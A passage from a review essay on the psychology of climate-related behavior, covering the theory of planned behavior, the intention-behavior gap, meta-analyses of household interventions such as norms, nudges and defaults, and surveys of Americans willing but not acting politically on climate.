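Armitage and Conner collected 185 tests of the theory, published by the end of 1997 and covering all kinds of behavior. On average, attitude, subjective norm and perceived control together explained 39 percent of the variation in people's intentions. Intention and perceived control explained 27 percent of the variation in what people later did. Perceived control added 6 percentage points to the explained variation in intentions, but only 2 to that in behavior.

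The subjective norm was the weakest of the three predictors of intention, with a correlation of .34, against .43 for control and .49 for attitude. Some of this weakness comes from poor measurement, because many studies asked only one question about the norm. The correlation was .28 in those studies and .38 in studies that asked several questions.

The figure of 27 percent overstates how well the theory predicts behavior, because most of the studies relied on what people said they had done. The theory explained 31 percent of the variation in self-reported behavior, but about 20 percent in behavior that was observed or taken from records. Armitage and Conner describe an extreme case in which Hessing, Elffers and Weigel (1988) found that taxpayers' attitudes and norms correlated with the tax evasion they admitted to, but not with the evasion in their official files.

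How researchers ask about intentions also matters. Attitude, norm and control explained 54 percent of the variation in what people said they *wanted* to do, but only 32 percent in what they said they *intended* to do. Yet wanting predicted behavior less well than intending did. Few studies measured wants, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense because people can want things without considering whether they could do them. Telling a pollster that you are worried is probably closer to wanting to act than to intending to.

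The best-known figures for environmental behavior come from *Twenty years after Hines, Hungerford, and Tomera* (Bamberg and Möser, 2007), which pooled 57 samples from studies of acts such as recycling, saving energy and choosing how to travel. Bamberg and Möser replaced the subjective norm with a moral norm, the feeling that one is obliged to act whatever others expect. Control, attitude and moral norm explained 52 percent of the variation in intentions, with nearly equal weights of .31, .29 and .29. Intention explained 27 percent of the variation in self-reported behavior. The direct path from control to behavior was not statistically significant.

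The 27 percent figure may also be too high. Results from small studies should scatter widely around the true value, but only two of the 15 correlations between intention and behavior that Bamberg and Möser found were below .20. They suspect that some researchers who found weak correlations never reported them.

Their most relevant finding for dormant concern is about problem awareness, meaning how far people know and recognize that there is an environmental problem. Awareness correlated at .63 with the moral norm, .40 with intention and just .19 with behavior, so the connection weakens at each step toward action. If awareness and behavior both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .19 means that about 56 percent of people with above-average awareness also do more than average, compared with 44 percent of everyone else. For intention, which correlated with behavior at .52, the same calculation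 gives 67 percent and 33 percent.

Raising awareness could still be worthwhile because awareness affects several of the later steps. Bamberg and Möser found that its indirect effects added up to more than the effect of attitude, control or moral norm alone. They caution that this total depends on their model being right and reflects correlations, which may not be causal.

### The size of the intention-behavior gap

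Estimates of how well intentions predict behavior vary with the studies included. Prestwich (2015) cites a 2002 review by Paschal Sheeran that covered 422 studies and 82,107 people, in which intentions explained 28 percent of the variation in behavior, a correlation of about .53. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined six meta-analyses and found a correlation of .42 across 465 studies, or about 18 percent of the variation.

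Even these correlations overstate how much a new intention affects behavior. A woman who has cycled to work for ten years intends to cycle next week and will, but she would probably do it without thinking. Her habit produces both the intention and the behavior. When Conner and Norman looked at the studies that took past behavior into account, the correlation fell from .42 to .22 for intentions and from .30 to .14 for attitudes. The corrected figures may be a little too low, because people answer questions about past and later behavior in the same way, which makes the two look more alike than they are.

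Experiments avoid the problem by changing people's intentions and measuring whether their behavior changes too. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, found 47 experiments that had randomly assigned people to a treatment or comparison group and had significantly strengthened the treated group's intentions. Across these experiments, treatment raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (d) relative to the comparison group, and behavior by 0.36. The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 percent of the comparison group, but exceeded only about 64 percent in behavior.

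Conner and Norman also describe two later reviews of the same kind. Rhodes and Dickau (2012) covered physical activity, and McDermott and colleagues (2016) covered physical activity and healthy eating.

| Review | Experiments | Change in intention (d) | Change in behavior (d) | Behavior ÷ intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
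| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

Psychologists often find the first row disappointing. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites it to show that a good predictor of behavior may not be a good means of changing it. The general point is right, but these numbers are weaker evidence for it than they seem. If the correlation of .53 were entirely due to intentions causing behavior, raising intentions by 0.66 should raise behavior by .53 × 0.66, or 0.35, which is almost exactly what the experiments found.

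A less-noticed comparison in Webb and Sheeran gives better evidence that changing intentions has only a weak effect on behavior. They also looked at 15 experiments that had failed to change intentions significantly (d = 0.07). Behavior in those experiments still rose by 0.20, so the treatments must have worked partly in other ways, for example by making people more confident. Subtracting these figures from the main ones leaves a rise of 0.16 in behavior for a rise of 0.59 in intention, or about 0.27 per unit of intention. This correction is crude because the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways, but the result is much closer to .22, the correlation that remains after accounting for past behavior, than to .53.

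Changing attitudes has similar effects. Conner and Norman report a 2016 meta-analysis of 87 interventions, with effect sizes of 0.47 for attitudes, 0.48 for intentions and 0.38 for behavior. The meta-analysis only included experiments that had succeeded in changing attitudes, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. It also covered health-related behaviors, such as diet and cancer screening, where the person who acts gets most of the benefit, whereas someone who drives less gets almost none of the benefit to the climate.

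### Which attitudes and intentions last

People vary widely around these averages. An intention can only guide behavior if the person still has it when the time comes to act, and Conner and Norman treat this stability as one of the most important conditions. In a 2007 study by Conner and Godin, intentions correlated with behavior at .60 among people whose intentions had stayed stable and at .27 among people whose intentions had shifted. Competing goals also weaken the connection. So does deprivation, probably because the same plan is harder to carry out with less money and time.

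Psychologists distinguish experiential attitudes, such as finding exercise pleasant, from instrumental ones, such as finding it healthy. In a 2017 meta-analysis that Conner and Norman cite, experiential attitudes predicted behavior better than instrumental ones (.28 against .10, each adjusted for the other). If the same holds for travel, a person who likes cycling will cycle more than one who thinks it is good for the planet.

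Attitudes also predict behavior better when they come to mind easily and when people consider them important. These two qualities roughly match the two parts of salience. When Conner and colleagues tested eight features of attitude strength together in a study of COVID-19 protective behavior, only importance still affected how well attitudes predicted behavior after they controlled for attitude stability. A concern that people rate as serious but seldom think about, and rank below their other concerns, therefore lacks two of the qualities that make attitudes better predictors of action.

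### Value-belief-norm theory

The theory of planned behavior starts with what a person expects from a particular act, whereas the value-belief-norm theory, which Paul Stern and his colleagues published in 1999, starts with what she cares about in general. Her values affect how aware she is of the environmental harm her actions do. That awareness makes her more likely to recognize that acting differently would help. This recognition creates a personal norm, the feeling that she is obliged to act, and the norm leads to action.

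Steg describes four types of values that matter for climate action: hedonic (pleasure and comfort), egoistic (wealth and power), altruistic (other people's welfare), and biospheric (nature for its own sake). Strong biospheric values start the chain most reliably, while hedonic and egoistic values often work against it because climate action tends to take money or effort. Nearly everyone holds all four to some degree, so people differ mostly in which they put first.

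For example, a man who loves wild places learns that his two flights a year produce more carbon dioxide than his heating. He realizes he could take the train instead and begins to feel he ought to. The chain leaves out whether there is a train, what it costs and whether his wife will agree to spend two days on it.

This omission is the best clue to what each theory predicts well. Value-belief-norm theory should do best when people face few obstacles, such as when they tell a researcher that they support a climate policy. It should do worse for commuting or home insulation, where the theory of planned behavior at least has a term for difficulty. Most of the successes that Steg lists for value-belief-norm theory fit this division, including support for climate policies, willingness to make sacrifices, environmental citizenship and the *intention* to drive less. But Steg also lists adopting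 sustainable innovations, which can be expensive, so the division is not exact.

Value-belief-norm theory is no safe guide to protest, since it was among the theories that failed to predict demonstrations in Stern's survey data.

The two theories can also work together. Moral norms had about the same weight as attitude and control in Bamberg and Möser's pooled data, which suggests that people consider both whether an act suits them and whether they owe it to others. How much a sense of obligation improves the prediction seems to depend on the act. Harland, Staats and Wilke found in 1999 that including it explained an additional 1 to 10 percentage points of the variation in five environmental intentions. Obligation is also hard to separate from attitude, with which it correlated at .67 in Bamberg and Möser's data. People who feel obliged to do something mostly come to think well of doing it,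 or people who think well of it come to feel obliged.

### Should psychologists retire the theory?

In 2014 Falko Sniehotta, Justin Presseau and Vera Araújo-Soares argued in an editorial that it was time to retire the theory of planned behavior. They objected that it leaves out influences that bypass deliberate intentions, such as habit, and that it had given too little help to people who design interventions. Ajzen replied that the critics had misunderstood the theory. He wrote that he had meant it to explain and predict intentions and behavior, not to explain how to change them, although it could help people decide what an intervention should target.

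The objection about missing influences has good support. Controlling for past behavior cuts the correlation between intentions and behavior roughly in half. If intentions and perceived control captured everything that leads to behavior, past behavior would add nothing to the prediction. In the experiments on attitudes, changes in intention explained only part of the change in behavior, so some of the effect did not go through intentions.

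One of the theory's central claims, that attitudes affect behavior only through intentions, holds up fairly well. Conner and Norman calculated that the correlation between attitudes and behavior falls from .30 to .12 after controlling for intentions. It falls to .04, which is not statistically different from zero, after also controlling for past behavior.

Ajzen's defense is fair, but it concedes a lot, because most people who use the theory in environmental research want to know how to get others to act, and for that they need a theory of change. The theory of planned behavior gives them a useful list of questions to ask first: whether people like the act, whether anyone expects it of them and whether they think they can do it. The Campbell paradigm offers less, since it combines every obstacle into a single measure of difficulty. But the theory of planned behavior helps them much less with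 getting someone who firmly intends to take the bus to actually take it.

### Where personal beliefs count for less

These averages might also depend on where the studies took place. *The most difficult thing in the world* (Kim and Sherman, 2025) reviews evidence that the link between believing in climate change and acting on it is stronger in individualistic countries, which emphasize personal choice, than in collectivistic countries, which emphasize the group. In the United States, the link is stronger among people with more money and education, and weaker among more religious people.

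Kim and Sherman think that a sense of personal control explains all these differences. People act on their private beliefs if they have learned from experience that their own choices decide what happens to them. Those whose lives depend more on family, employers or, as they see it, God have less reason to consult their beliefs before acting. In one experiment Kim and Sherman cite, researchers reminded Americans of lower socioeconomic status of a time when they had controlled an event unrelated to the environment. Afterwards these people were more likely to act on their beliefs about climate change.

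This sense of control is broader than Ajzen's perceived behavioral control, which concerns a single act. But the pattern fits his equation if the weights differ between cultures. Suppose, with invented weights, that attitude counts for 0.5 and the subjective norm for 0.1 in one country, and the reverse in another. A campaign that raises everyone's attitude by 2 points strengthens intentions by 1 point in the first country and by 0.2 in the second. A campaign that convinces people that their neighbors expect them to act strengthens intentions more in the second country. Kim and Sherman report that perceived social norms predict climate action more strongly in collectivistic cultures.

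Much of the evidence comes from Kim, Sherman and their collaborators. A good part of it measures people's stated support for environmental action rather than their behavior, although some studies tracked actual purchases. The claim that one psychological mechanism explains the effects of nationality, class and religion needs more testing by other researchers.

People may do a lot for the environment even when their beliefs only weakly predict their actions. Collectivistic people tend to support environmental protection more than individualistic people do. Richer people emit more greenhouse gas than poorer people, even though their beliefs predict their climate action better. Religious people may protect the environment because they believe God has told them to take care of the world, whatever they think of climate science. A survey that counted only action motivated by personal concern would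 miss them.

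## Interventions that changed household behavior

Researchers can try to cut household emissions by changing what people think, using information, appeals, messages about the neighbors, commitments or if-then plans. They can also change the circumstances in which people act, using defaults, prices or infrastructure. In the terms of the Campbell paradigm, the first approach mostly strengthens attitudes and the second makes acts easier. Some measures do a bit of both. For example, a letter that shows a family how much electricity its neighbors use changes what the family believes and also makes waste a little more embarrassing.

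Showing that an intervention worked requires a comparison group. If a utility mails out energy tips in January and electricity use falls by April, the drop is mostly due to warmer weather. The most reliable tests randomly assign households to a treatment or comparison group, so that weather and electricity prices affect both groups alike.

### Working on the mind

Information is the most popular approach. *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* (Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues, 2019) pooled 144 estimates from 83 studies. It included only randomized trials that measured what people did in real-world settings, and excluded interventions that involved money or regulation. Energy-saving tips, labels, in-home displays and other forms of information accounted for 53 of the estimates. Information improved behavior by 0.048 standard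 deviations (d). If 20 of every 100 households would have acted anyway, an effect of that size adds one or two more.

People may learn the facts and still not want to act on them. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 short interventions on 7,624 American adults who already believed in climate change. Some participants learned how much various actions would cut emissions, and others received an estimate of their carbon footprint. The information raised their response efficacy, the belief that an action would reduce the risk once performed, for actions taken by many people. But they had no stronger intention to take those actions than a control group did.

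Appeals ask people to act out of responsibility or cooperation. They had a larger average effect in Nisa and colleagues' data (d = 0.27), but that average comes from only ten estimates, which varied a lot.

Norm messages tell people what others do. A well-known example is the home energy report, a letter in which a utility compares a household's energy use with that of its neighbors. A family that thought its use was normal may discover that it uses far more than its neighbors and start looking for the reason. But a family that uses less might decide it can use more, which would undo some of the benefit.

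Across 32 estimates covering about 720,000 households and individuals, social comparisons had an average effect of only 0.077, but in some trials the effect persisted after the comparisons stopped. Nisa and colleagues describe a follow-up by Hunt Allcott and Todd Rogers of households that had received energy comparisons for two years. Once the comparisons ended, the effect shrank by 10 to 20 percent a year. At that rate, half of it would remain after three to seven years. Paul Ferraro and colleagues sent households a single comparison of their water use, and more than two years later they were still using 1.3 percent less water than the comparison group.

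Commitments, such as a signed pledge to recycle for a month, had the largest average effect of any method (d = 0.48, from ten estimates). But researchers can test a commitment only on people who agree to make one. If, hypothetically, one household in five agreed and the rest carried on as before, the average effect across all households would be only about 0.1.

If-then plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions, are for people who have already decided to act. A person decides in advance what they will do and when. For example, a woman who packed her gym bag on Tuesday but went home after work might have planned, "If I leave the office on Tuesday, then I take the bus to the gym." She would not have to decide again at the end of a tiring day. The plan should have no effect on someone who never meant to go to the gym.

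This makes if-then plans the obvious remedy for the intention-behavior gap, but it is hard to tell from the pooled trials how well they work for climate-related acts, because Nisa and colleagues grouped the plans with goal-setting, commitments and mindfulness, and most participants were volunteers. Sinclair and colleagues had participants choose an action, such as taking a train instead of flying, and then imagine the obstacles and how to get around them. The exercise strengthened participants' intentions, but nobody checked whether they acted on those intentions, which is the main purpose of an if-then plan.

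### Changing the situation

A default is what people get if they do nothing. The woman in the earlier example would have had to make a tedious phone call to get a green electricity tariff. If her utility made that tariff the default, she would need to call only to opt out. Some people keep a default because they like it, some because they take it as a recommendation, and many because they never think about it.

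Nisa and colleagues suggest that utilities could make renewable electricity the default, but their data included no trials of this. Nudges, which change how choices are arranged without banning anything or changing prices, had a fairly large average effect (d = 0.35), but that average comes from measures such as moving recycling bins closer, shrinking plates and setting air conditioning to a higher temperature. They also describe a study by Verena Kurz, in which a restaurant changed its layout for three months. Customers were still eating 4 percent less meat in the three months after the change ended, perhaps because they had formed new habits. An electricity default doesn't depend on people forming habits, because it keeps working as long as it stays in place.

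The Massachusetts bottle deposit suggests that prices can change the behavior even of people who don't care about the climate. But the evidence compares bottles with Boston's recycling in general, not with bottles in a similar state without a deposit, so it can't show how much of the difference was due to the money. Nisa and colleagues cite findings that price changes and subsidies reduced electricity demand less than expected. Magnus Bergquist and colleagues, however, concluded in *Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors* (2023) that financial incentives and social comparisons were the most effective of six types of intervention, and that education and feedback were the least effective.

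How a program offers the money matters too, because a subsidy only works if households notice it, trust it and can manage the paperwork. In a review of American conservation programs by Paul Stern and colleagues, participation varied tenfold between programs with the same type and size of incentive. Programs that subsidized home insulation did worse if they required an energy audit first.

Stern (2020), in *A reexamination on how behavioral interventions can promote household action*, argues that persuasion is much more effective when another measure removes the obstacles at the same time. The Campbell formula gives a reason to expect this. In the invented town from the earlier example, a campaign that strengthened everyone's attitude by one unit added 7 percentage points to the share of people living without a car. If better trains first make living without a car two units easier, the same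 one-unit change in attitude adds 23 points, from 27 to 50 percent.

The effect of infrastructure is hard to test because a city can't build railway lines for randomly chosen households. Researchers can instead compare changes in different places, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose cycling rises from 10 to 16 percent of commuters in a town that builds bike lanes, and from 10 to 13 percent in a similar town that builds none (again, invented figures). The estimated effect of the lanes is 3 percentage points rather than 6. The comparison fails if the first town built the lanes because cycling was already growing faster there.

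### What the randomized trials found

The table shows the average effects that Nisa and colleagues found for each method, with the average number of people behind each estimate.

| Method | Estimates | People per estimate | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 53 | about 44,400 | 0.05 |
| Social comparison | 32 | about 22,500 | 0.08 |
| Appeals | 10 | about 600 | 0.27 |
| Engagement, including commitments and if-then plans | 38 | about 280 | 0.25 |
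| Nudges | 11 | about 70 | 0.35 |

Nudges had the largest average effect, but researchers tested them on only 795 people. In general, small trials found larger effects. The average was 0.34 in trials with at most 100 people per group and 0.03 in trials with 500 or more, which supplied 99 percent of the participants. The average was also higher among people who had volunteered (0.28) than among those who hadn't (0.04). Nudges and social comparisons still stood out when Nisa and colleagues accounted for sample size, volunteering and type of behavior together. They consider the estimate for nudges robust because the 11 results agreed with one another. This agreement is weak evidence, because trials this small have such wide margins of error that their results can seem to agree even when the true effects differ.

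Across all methods, the average effect size (d) was 0.093. Nisa and colleagues translate this into a 6.6 percent "probability of benefit," which they define as the chance that a random person in the treated group improves more than a random person in the control group. This can't be right, because the chance would be about 50 percent even if the treatment did nothing. They divided d by √2 but left out the next step, which converts the result into a probability. If behavior follows a bell curve, the correct figure is about 52.6 percent, so the effect is still very small.

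The interventions worked best on recycling (d = 0.46), which does relatively little to cut emissions. They barely affected car use or the purchase of efficient appliances (both 0.04), and no trials covered flying. Stern objected that the trials mostly covered frequent acts, whereas one-time purchases matter more for emissions. *Reply to 'A reexamination on how behavioral interventions can promote household action'*, by Nisa and her coauthors, cited estimates that eating fewer animal products cuts a person's footprint by 22 percent and buying a fuel-efficient vehicle cuts it by 9 percent.

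Only 15 of the 83 studies checked whether the effect lasted after the intervention ended. The average effect at follow-up was 0.13, slightly larger than the effect during the interventions, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.28 to 0.42, so the data are compatible with both complete fading and no fading. Nisa and colleagues found no evidence that the effect lasted, which many people have since repeated as a finding that the effects fade. Half of the interventions lasted a week or less, so it would be surprising if most of them had changed a household permanently.

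### Why the averages differ

Other researchers have calculated larger average effects, in one case from the same data. Van der Linden and Goldberg (2020), in *Alternative meta-analysis of behavioral interventions to promote action on climate change*, reanalyzed the trials that Nisa and colleagues had collected and got an average effect size of about 0.20 instead of 0.093. They calculated that if 20 percent of people would act anyway, a program with an effect of 0.093 has to reach 38 people to get one more to act, while a program with an effect of 0.20 has to reach 16.

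The two teams disagree about how much weight small trials should get. In this kind of meta-analysis, the weight of each trial is

w = 1/(v + τ²)

where v is the uncertainty of that trial's own result and τ² measures how much the true effects differ between trials. If τ² is small, v dominates and the largest trials count for nearly everything. If τ² is large, the weights are more equal.

In an invented example, a large trial has an effect of 0.03 and a sampling variance (v) of 0.0001, and a small trial has an effect of 0.35 and a v of 0.04. If the variance between trials (τ²) is 0.005, the large trial gets 90 percent of the weight and the average effect is 0.06. If τ² is 0.05, the large trial gets 64 percent and the average is 0.14. Van der Linden and Goldberg point out that the method Nisa and colleagues used tends to underestimate τ² when trials differ as much as the ones they pooled. This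 is probably right statistically, but the correction gives more weight to small trials, which are the most likely to overestimate effects.

Publication bias can inflate the effects reported in small trials. Suppose an intervention has a true effect of 0.1 and many teams test it with 50 people in each group. By chance, about 7 percent of them will find a statistically significant benefit, and their average result will be about 0.48. If only these teams publish, the intervention will appear nearly five times as effective as it is. With 5,000 people per group, almost every team would find a significant benefit, and their average result would be close to 0.1.

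Bergquist and colleagues combined ten earlier meta-analyses, which covered 430 studies, and found an average effect size of 0.31. It fell to 0.18 when they counted each study once and adjusted for publication bias. They translate 0.18 into a change of 7 percentage points, but in 32 interventions with more than 9,000 participants each, the change was only about 2 points.

Bergquist and colleagues suggest a more innocent explanation for the difference between large and small studies. Large programs often mail home energy reports to people who didn't ask for them, while small ones often talk to volunteers face to face. Talking to people may work better than writing to them. In that case the small studies are accurate but describe a method that would be very expensive to use across a whole country. Both explanations are probably partly true, and both imply that a government planning a national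 mailing should expect about 2 points rather than 7. Bergquist's average also includes financial incentives, which Nisa and colleagues excluded.

The dispute over publication bias extends to social comparison, which both teams rate among the better methods. Hoppen and colleagues pooled 79 randomized trials from across the behavioral sciences, with over 1.3 million participants, and concluded that social comparison works. František Bartoš, Zuzana Irsova and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in a preprint, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals Evidence Against Social Comparison*. They also note that Hoppen's team had some concern about bias in 66 of the 79 trials. Publication bias is less of a problem for the evidence on home energy reports than for most uses of social comparison, because the energy and water trials are so large. The reports' small effect is therefore easier to believe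 than the large effect of nudges.

*A systematic review to assess the evidence-based effectiveness, content, and success factors* (Rau, Nicolai and Stoll-Kleemann, 2022) counted successes instead of averaging effects, and its results were similar. It covered 54 publications from 2010 to 2021, and most of the interventions had small positive effects or none.

### Eleven interventions in 63 countries

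*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions in one experiment with 59,440 participants in 63 countries, whereas meta-analyses compare interventions that different teams tested on different people. This is the experiment in which liberals and conservatives planted about equally many trees. The organizers invited researchers around the world to propose interventions that took five minutes or less, and chose these 11 from 36 proposals. They randomly assigned each participant to one intervention or to a control group that read a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

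| Intervention | What participants did | Trees planted, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological distance | Read about recent disasters in their region and wrote about how climate change would affect them | Fewer |
| Letter to a future generation | Wrote to a young child who would read the letter as an adult | Fewer |
| Negative emotion | Read "doom and gloom" facts about the consequences | Fewer |
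| Working together | Read a flier inviting them to join in with others, then answered 15 questions about it | Fewer |
| Effective collective action | Read about campaigns that had succeeded | No increase |
| Future self | Wrote a letter to themselves from the year 2030 | No increase |
| Scientific consensus | Read that 99 percent of climate scientists agree | No increase |
| Dynamic norms | Read that more and more people are taking action | No increase |
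| Pluralistic ignorance | Guessed how many compatriots call climate change an emergency, then saw the real figure | No increase |
| Binding moral foundations | Read a patriotic appeal and saw the national flag | No increase |
| System justification | Read that climate change threatens their national way of life | No increase |

Participants then rated their agreement with four statements about climate change and nine climate policies, on scales from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a post about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could plant up to eight real trees. To earn each tree, they had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and they could stop at any time.

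The best intervention for belief was reducing psychological distance, which raised it by 2.3 percentage points. The letter to a future generation raised policy support by 2.6 points. Negative emotion increased the share of people willing to post by 12.1 points. But no intervention increased tree planting, and the four that Vlasceanu and colleagues name in their results reduced it, including all three of these winners. (In their discussion they say that half of the interventions reduced it.)

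The simplest explanation for the reductions is that the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest. Participants who had just spent several minutes writing a letter may not have felt like searching for numbers. After adjustment for time, the last five interventions in the table appeared to increase tree planting. This result is only suggestive, because the time people spend on an intervention depends partly on how it affects them, so the adjusted comparison is no longer randomized.

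Vivid descriptions of disaster may also have made planting a few trees seem pointless. Participants are less likely to have felt they had done their part by supporting a policy or agreeing to share a post, since those who did so planted more trees than the others in every group.

The task also had a ceiling, because 53 percent of the control group completed all eight pages and no intervention could have led them to plant more trees. Sinclair and colleagues add that the task didn't direct people toward anything they could keep doing in everyday life. It is therefore weak evidence of whether the same messages would get someone to insulate an attic.

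Still, the result fits the rest of the evidence. Raising belief by 2 points can't be expected to change behavior much, because awareness and behavior are only weakly related. Average belief was already 86 out of 100 and average policy support 72, which left little to gain from persuasion. The effects also varied by audience. For example, negative emotion lowered policy support among people who doubted climate change. In a linked study, academics' predictions of the effects on tree planting among Americans were no better than simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would work.

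Vlasceanu and colleagues also built a website where anyone can look up the effects in particular groups. The patriotic appeal increased tree planting by 40 percent among Australians under 40 and reduced it by 24 percent among wealthy Japanese. With 11 interventions, 63 countries and several ways to divide each country's participants, some differences this large will appear by chance. They are most useful as ideas for new experiments.

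### Does a default close the gap or bypass it?

A default can change what people do without making them care more. Whether this closes the attitude-behavior gap depends on what they already wanted.

In a hypothetical example, 70 of 100 households would choose green electricity at the price on offer if they thought about it, but only 10 of them have signed up. The utility then makes green electricity the default, and 90 households end up with it, including all 70 that want it. The default closes the gap for 60 households by giving them what they would have chosen, without appealing to their attitudes. It opens a gap in the other direction for another 20, which now buy green electricity they wouldn't have chosen.

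The utility could find out how many households are in each group by reminding everyone which tariff they have, what it costs and how to leave with one click. Without a reminder, households may stay only because they don't read their bills, but those that stay after one probably approve of the tariff.

Whether customers approve of a green default matters more for behavior the default doesn't cover than for power plant emissions, which are the same either way. A default makes one act much more likely but may leave others unchanged, whereas a stronger attitude makes many acts a little more likely. A household that never noticed its green tariff has no new reason to turn down the heating, and it will lose the tariff if it moves to a town where the default is coal.

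Defaults also work only for acts that someone else can perform on a person's behalf, such as a utility switching a customer to green electricity. They don't apply to cycling to work or going to a protest, which people have to do themselves.

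## Moving concerned people to political action on climate

Many Americans say they would sign a petition or write to an official about climate change, but far fewer have done so.

### The willing but inactive

*The attitude-behavior gap on climate action* (2024), from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, combines six surveys of 6,190 American adults that the center ran with Yale between 2021 and 2023. Respondents said how likely they would be to take four political actions on global warming "if a person you like and respect asked you to," and how often they had taken each one in the past year. While 51 percent said they definitely or probably would sign a petition, only 16 percent had signed one. The figures were 28 and 8 percent for contacting government officials, and 29 and 6 percent for volunteering.

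Thirty percent of adults said they *definitely* would take at least one of the four actions, but half of them had taken none in the past year. The center's estimate of over 100 million people in the whole willing group is too high, because the United States has roughly 260 million adults, and 30 percent of that is about 78 million. About 39 million people are therefore willing but inactive.

The table compares these two groups with all other adults.

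| Percentage who | Willing and active | Willing but inactive | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss global warming with family and friends | 78 | 50 | 23 |
| Hear other people talk about it | 52 | 29 | 15 |
| Hear about it in the media | 71 | 56 | 49 |
| Say their family and friends make an effort to reduce it | 73 | 46 | 28 |
| Say it matters to their family and friends that they act | 71 | 59 | 31 |
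| Are confident that people like them can affect what the federal government does | 74 | 61 | 36 |
| Are confident that people like them can affect what corporations do | 62 | 55 | 35 |

People in the willing-but-inactive group feel a lot of social pressure. They are 28 points more likely than everyone else to say their family and friends want them to act, and only 12 points less likely than the active group. The two willing groups differ more in whether their family and friends take action themselves (27 points) and in discussing global warming (28 points). So the expectations of others may help make people willing, while those who go on to act mostly have friends who are already doing something and talk about it.

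The causation could also run the other way. A woman who volunteers for a climate group will meet people who work on climate change and talk about it often, even if none of her friends did before she joined.

*Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), the latest report from Yale and George Mason, shows much the same gap. In April 2026, 31 percent of registered voters said they would contact officials about global warming if someone they liked and respected asked them to, while 10 percent had done so in the past year. Only 2 percent were taking part in a campaign to convince elected officials to act, but another 10 percent said they definitely would join one.

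Some people who are concerned about climate change but take no political action are being consistent, because they only said they would act if someone they knew asked them, and nobody has. The George Mason center reports that the most common reason registered voters give for not contacting officials is that nobody has ever asked them to. Others say that it wouldn't make any difference, that they aren't activists, or that they don't know whom to contact or what to say.

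But the surveys also make some people look more consistent than they are. Someone who says she would definitely volunteer but has only signed a petition counts as active. When the center compared willingness to donate with actual donations, 40 percent of those who said they would definitely donate also said they had not done so in the past year.

Besides the lack of an invitation, there are three common explanations for why willing people don't act. They may doubt that people like them can succeed together (low collective efficacy). They may think few others share their views (misperceived norms). Or they may live among people who avoid the subject (silence).

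### Doubting that the group can succeed

Psychologists use "efficacy" for several different beliefs. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to write to her senator in support of a bill to reduce methane leaks. If she doubts that she can write a decent letter, her self-efficacy is low. Self-efficacy is close to what Ajzen calls perceived behavioral control. If she thinks the letter would do nothing for the climate, her response efficacy is low. If she thinks that even thousands of people writing together couldn't get the bill passed, her collective efficacy is low. A sample letter would help with the first problem but not the others.

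In politics, response efficacy can easily be low while collective efficacy is high. One more letter will almost never change a senator's vote, so the woman may be right that hers won't reduce the risk, even if she is also right that ten thousand letters would.

Registered voters are more confident about influencing their local government than the federal government or corporations. In the 2026 survey, 46 percent were at least moderately confident that people like them, working together, could affect what their local government does about global warming. The figure was 37 percent for the federal government and 36 percent for corporations.

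Collective efficacy is one of three causes of action in the social identity model of collective action, which Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears published in 2008. The other two are a sense of injustice, such as anger that poor countries suffer from the emissions of rich ones, and identification with a group, such as thinking of oneself as part of the climate movement. In the model, identification leads to action directly and also strengthens the other two causes, because people who feel they belong to a group are angrier when someone wrongs it and more confident that it can win. The theory of planned behavior has no term for belonging to a group, so the social identity model may better explain why someone who agrees with every demand on a petition still says they are not an activist.

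A person who expects a large crowd at a protest may feel more confident that it will succeed, but may also conclude that it will succeed without her. In *Free-Riding for Future*, Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021) tested which effect was stronger at the global climate strike of September 20, 2019. Two weeks before the strike, they recruited adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne and asked them what percentage of participants in the survey would attend the local rally. They then used randomly assigned information to shift these estimates, asked for the estimates again, and in December asked 1,510 people whether they had gone. Each additional percentage point of expected attendance lowered a person's own chance of attending by 0.67 percentage points.

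On average, participants initially expected 25 percent of the people in the survey to attend, but only 11 percent said they did. If the result is right, a lower, more accurate forecast would have led more of them to attend. However, this is one study of one day of protest, it relies on self-reported attendance, and Jarke-Neuert and colleagues say earlier experiments on other protests had mixed results.

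The finding is consistent with the idea that collective efficacy leads to action, because believing that a group can win if people turn up is different from believing that they will turn up anyway. An organizer who says "last year 500 of us stopped the pipeline" strengthens the belief that the group can win, while one who says "we expect 50,000 people on Friday" mostly strengthens the belief that people will turn up anyway.

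### Underestimating how many people agree

People may also stay quiet because they think they are in the minority. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group share the same false belief about what the others think. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked a representative sample of 6,119 Americans to estimate how many other Americans worried about climate change and how many supported each of four climate policies. They compared the estimates with national polls from the same year that used the same policy descriptions.

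| | Actual percentage | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about climate change | 66 | 43 |
| Carbon tax, with the money returned to taxpayers | 67 | 37 |
| Wind and solar power on public land | 80 | 43 |
| All electricity from renewable sources | 66 | 40 |
| Green New Deal | 66 | 38 |

Between 79 and 88 percent of participants estimated too low, depending on the question. Republicans' estimates were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats', but Democrats also thought that only a minority supported these policies. People were no better at judging opinion in their own state. People in more conservative places and those who followed conservative news underestimated support by more, even after Sparkman and colleagues controlled for participants' own politics.

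Uninformed guessing explains only part of this. People who don't know often answer 50 percent, and many participants did, but if everyone had guessed this way, the averages would have been close to 50 percent instead of around 40.
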